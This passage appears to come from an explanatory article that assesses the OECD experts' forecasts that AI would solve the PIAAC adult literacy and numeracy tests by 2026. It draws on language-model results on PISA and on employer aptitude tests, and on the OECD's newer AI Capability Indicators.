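The OECD still thought it "safe to conclude" that AI's rapid progress would have important effects on employment, especially for workers with weak literacy and numeracy. One reason not to read the 59% as a share of jobs that AI could take over is that, in the OECD's own data, workers rarely used literacy alone. About 36% of all workers combined daily use of literacy with at least five of eight other kinds of skill, such as organising, influencing people or physical work, while fewer than 1% used literacy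 every day with none of the eight.

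## The forecasts for 2026 and the record of language models

The OECD asked for forecasts in both rating exercises. In the 2016 pilot, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser judged, question by question, what AI would be able to do ten years later. In 2021 all 11 experts did the same for 2026, which was then five years away. The table gives the majority verdicts from the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*

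| Difficulty of questions | Literacy, forecast in 2016 | Literacy, forecast in 2021 | Numeracy, forecast in 2016 | Numeracy, forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 91% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Only three experts made the 2016 forecasts for 2026, so two of them were enough for a majority. The three were also the pilot's most sceptical raters in numeracy. They gave AI 40% on the hardest numeracy questions in 2026, while the full group had given it 75% on the same questions for 2016. The 2026 figure is lower only because of who made the forecasts, not because the experts expected AI to get worse.

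By 2021 the experts had several reasons to be more optimistic. Language models had improved quickly since 2018, and companies were investing heavily in them. In numeracy, researchers had just released large sets of mathematical problems for training and testing AI, and were paying more attention to multimodal models, which process images, tables and text together. The experts were also more comfortable with a five-year horizon, because they often had to predict three to five years ahead when applying for research grants.

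The 100% in the 2021 forecasts came from a majority rule that counts a rating of 75% as a full Yes, so the experts were not necessarily certain. If six experts were 75% confident on every question that AI would succeed by 2026 and five were 25% confident, the forecast would be 100%, though the experts' average confidence would be 52%. The real majorities may have been much larger, but the OECD did not give their size in its chapter on the forecasts.

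The four specialists in mathematical reasoning each gave one rating for whether AI could do the whole numeracy test in five years' time, rather than a forecast for each question. Apart from a tie, a majority vote on a single item can only produce 0% or 100%, so their 100% gives no information about particular questions. The OECD reported the result as a forecast for 2026, but five years from September 2022 is September 2027.

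The OECD's shorter statements leave out most of this. The OECD wrote in the abstract of the 2023 publication that, according to experts, "AI will solve the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026". The OECD's later report on the adult survey, *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?*, extends the forecast to all the survey's tasks "within a few years". By then the survey also tested adaptive problem solving, on which the experts had not rated AI in 2021.

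### What would count as fulfilment

Read strictly, the forecast requires AI to answer all 57 literacy questions and all 56 numeracy questions correctly. Few people could do that, since even an adult in the middle of Level 4 gets about a third of the Level 4 literacy questions wrong. A system that answered 54 of the 57 literacy questions correctly would outperform nearly every adult but still fall short of the forecast.

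The forecasts are easier to meet in another respect. The experts were rating what a team could build within one year and with USD 1 million. If the same limits apply to the forecasts, an existing model that missed a few questions in 2026 would not prove them wrong, because a year of work might correct the errors. This also makes the forecasts hard to refute, since nobody is likely to spend that much money just to test them.

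The existing questions are enough for the narrow reading, but a tester who follows the general reading would need unpublished ones, because a model's training data may include published questions. The tester would also have to decide how many attempts to allow, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Nobody appears to have published a language model's results on PIAAC's questions. The OECD mentioned in 2025 that evaluators had occasionally tested AI on PISA and PIAAC, but its own two PIAAC exercises used expert ratings. Any assessment of the forecasts therefore has to rely on other tests.

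### The first tests of language models

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used an upgraded version of GPT-3, the model that the experts often had in mind. OpenAI had trained the upgraded version further on good answers written by people. People then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it towards answers that people preferred. The OECD described ChatGPT in the 2023 publication as an example of AI's literacy, but did not test it on PIAAC. The OECD noted that ChatGPT could give plausible but false answers, and often failed to ask for clarification when a request was incomplete.

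The OECD tested language models on PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), GPT-3.5 correctly answered 35% of a set of mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 answered 40% in March 2023, compared with an average of 51% for students. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science.

The OECD concluded that AI was quickly catching up with students in mathematics. If it had kept gaining five points every four months, it would have matched them in about nine months, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The gap between the models' results in reading and mathematics is the stronger finding. It is similar to the pattern in the experts' 2021 ratings, which placed AI higher in literacy than in numeracy.

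*The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024) reports a much larger gap. The study used two commercial tests that employers give to job applicants, mostly new graduates. In the verbal test, applicants read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or impossible to judge. In one example, team members have a mentor and department managers have a mentee, but the passage does not say whether team leaders have either, so it is impossible to judge whether every employee is a mentor or a mentee.

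In the quantitative test, test-takers find the missing number in a sequence, which may follow more than one rule. For example, the missing number in 3, 4, 8, 10, 13, ? is 16, because 3, 8, 13 alternates with 4, 10, 16. Hickman and colleagues ran both tests in late 2023 and compared the models with thousands of real applicants.

| Model | Verbal score (out of 24) | Rank among applicants | Quantitative score (out of 20) | Rank among applicants |
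|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.4 | 45th percentile | 3.5 | 5th percentile |
| GPT-4 | 19.5 | 95th percentile | 6.3 | 12th percentile |

GPT-4 thus did better than about 95% of applicants on one test and worse than most on the other. A multiple-choice version of the number test raised the two models' average from the 8th percentile to the 15th. When Hickman and colleagues also moved the missing number to the end of every sequence, the average rose to the 29th. The models produce text from left to right, and this change put all the information before the gap.

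GPT-3.5's score also depended on the prompt. It answered 7 of the 24 verbal questions correctly when given the passage and a bare question, but 14 when the prompt included a worked example, which raised it from the 9th percentile to the 63rd. A low score on PIAAC could likewise be due to a poor prompt, a weak model, or both.

The verbal test resembles PIAAC's literacy questions fairly closely, so GPT-4's score supports the experts' optimism about reading. The number test is less like PIAAC's numeracy questions, which use prices, charts and quantities from everyday life. Most of the applicants had also graduated or were about to, so a model at the 12th percentile among them would probably rank higher among all adults.

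### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Hickman and colleagues suggested that just making models larger would bring diminishing gains, and that the best models might already be close to the limit. Models have improved a great deal since then. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Models were also reaching the top of other tests within months, although the designers had expected those tests to stay difficult for years.

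These tests are much harder than PIAAC, but a high score on them does not guarantee a perfect score on PIAAC. The remaining doubts are about particular kinds of question.

One question is whether AI can read charts and tables, such as the two financial bar charts that had divided the experts. The closest recent evidence comes from JMMMU-Pro, a test of Japanese academic and cultural questions that combine images and text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led 14 models with 87%, according to the 21 June issue of The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks test results. To score this well, a model must extract information from pictures and reason about it. But the overall score does not separate charts from other images, and many of PIAAC's charts are probably easier to interpret than academic material.

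The evidence on counting objects in pictures, such as the pilot's packaged bottles, is weaker. According to the OECD, the best vision systems by November 2024 could handle modest variations in lighting and in the shape and appearance of objects, but not large ones. This judgement is general and now two years old, so it does not show whether a current model would count the bottles correctly.

Multi-step word problems probably give language models less trouble now than when GPT-4 answered 40% of the PISA mathematics tasks, because leading models have made large gains on much harder tests. If a current model gets PIAAC's question about the salesperson's travel claim wrong, it has most likely misread the log.

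PIAAC also asks people to click on or highlight some of their answers. Hickman and colleagues avoided this by sending their questions to the models as text. A tester could do something similar with PIAAC, for example by asking a model to name the right time period instead of clicking on it. This would test numeracy fairly but leave out part of what the adults had to do. The scores above don't directly measure whether models can click on or highlight the right answer.

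The last doubt was whether one system could handle every format. In 2021 even an optimist imagined a separate program for each type of numeracy question. Two years later, GPT-4 alone could take the PISA tasks in three subjects and both of the applicants' tests, and it accepted images as well as text. A single model for all of PIAAC's formats is therefore no longer hypothetical, though its reliability may still vary by format, as GPT-4's two percentile ranks show.

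On this evidence, AI can probably meet the literacy forecast, at least with the development allowance. The numeracy forecast is probably right for questions with only text and numbers, but less certain for those that depend on pictures. The 2016 forecast of 40% on the hardest numeracy questions now looks far too low. However, failing a single question like the one with the bottles would make a forecast of 100% wrong.

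### From expert ratings to capability indicators

While models were improving, the OECD changed how it measured them. Its Volume 2 (2023) covers the AIFS project's second stage, in 2021 and 2022. Besides having experts rate AI on education tests, the OECD tried having them rate it on occupational certification exams, which contain complex practical tasks. It also commissioned methods for selecting direct measures of AI, such as benchmark results, and combining them into indicators.

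Yvette Graham, one of the two most optimistic literacy raters in 2021, reviewed the existing language benchmarks for the volume. In the same volume, Guillaume Avrin, Elena Messina and Swen Ribeiro covered evaluations by the American and French national measurement institutes. For the next stage, the OECD planned indicators that would still draw on expert judgement, along with direct assessments.

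The result was *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, which the OECD published as a beta version in June 2025. The project had originally planned a full assessment for 2022 and 2023. The indicators cover nine areas, including language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. A core group of 30 experts in computing, psychology and testing helped develop them, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts look first for evidence such as benchmarks and competitions, and use their own judgement where it is missing.

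Each indicator has five levels, which are unrelated to the PIAAC levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and AI at level 5 would match every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, AI must show most of that level's capabilities consistently and reliably. The OECD placed AI at level 3 in both language and vision, as of November 2024.

Language models such as GPT-4o only just reached level 3. They could work with text, speech and images in many languages, but they still reasoned unreliably, invented information and could not keep learning from experience. In vision, a few systems had some level 4 capabilities, but the experts did not consider them reliable enough for that rating. AI was at level 2 in problem solving.

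These levels cannot show whether the forecasts for 2026 were right, because a level 3 in language does not correspond to any share of PIAAC questions or to any group of adults. The OECD acknowledged that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and that it still had to make these comparisons clearer. It also now saw human tests such as PIAAC mainly as a source of ideas for new AI tests. The new method covers far more abilities and uses more evidence from real systems, but it no longer allows the direct comparison with adults that had made PIAAC attractive.

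The scales are also inconsistent in places. AI stops inventing false information only at level 5 of the knowledge and memory scale, but it can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3 of the critical thinking scale. The OECD said it might need to harmonise the scales on this point. It also cautioned that AI's position at levels 2 and 3 is partly a result of the scales' design, which puts past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top.

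The ratings were already somewhat old when they came out. The experts had considered a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but found it too brittle for a higher rating in problem solving. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition and promised an update in early 2026.

That update does not seem to have appeared. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew its first comments in February 2026, still called the indicators a beta version and made updating them a priority for the year. In May the project published a method for comparing AI's capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. The OECD found that AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs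 that need contextual judgement, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

The OECD also planned to return to expert opinion. From 2026, a standing panel would answer monthly questions about abilities that public benchmarks do not cover. Separate groups would study research plans to identify possible breakthroughs, and work on new tests for AI would begin in 2027. The OECD's latest published levels for language and vision still describe the systems of November 2024.
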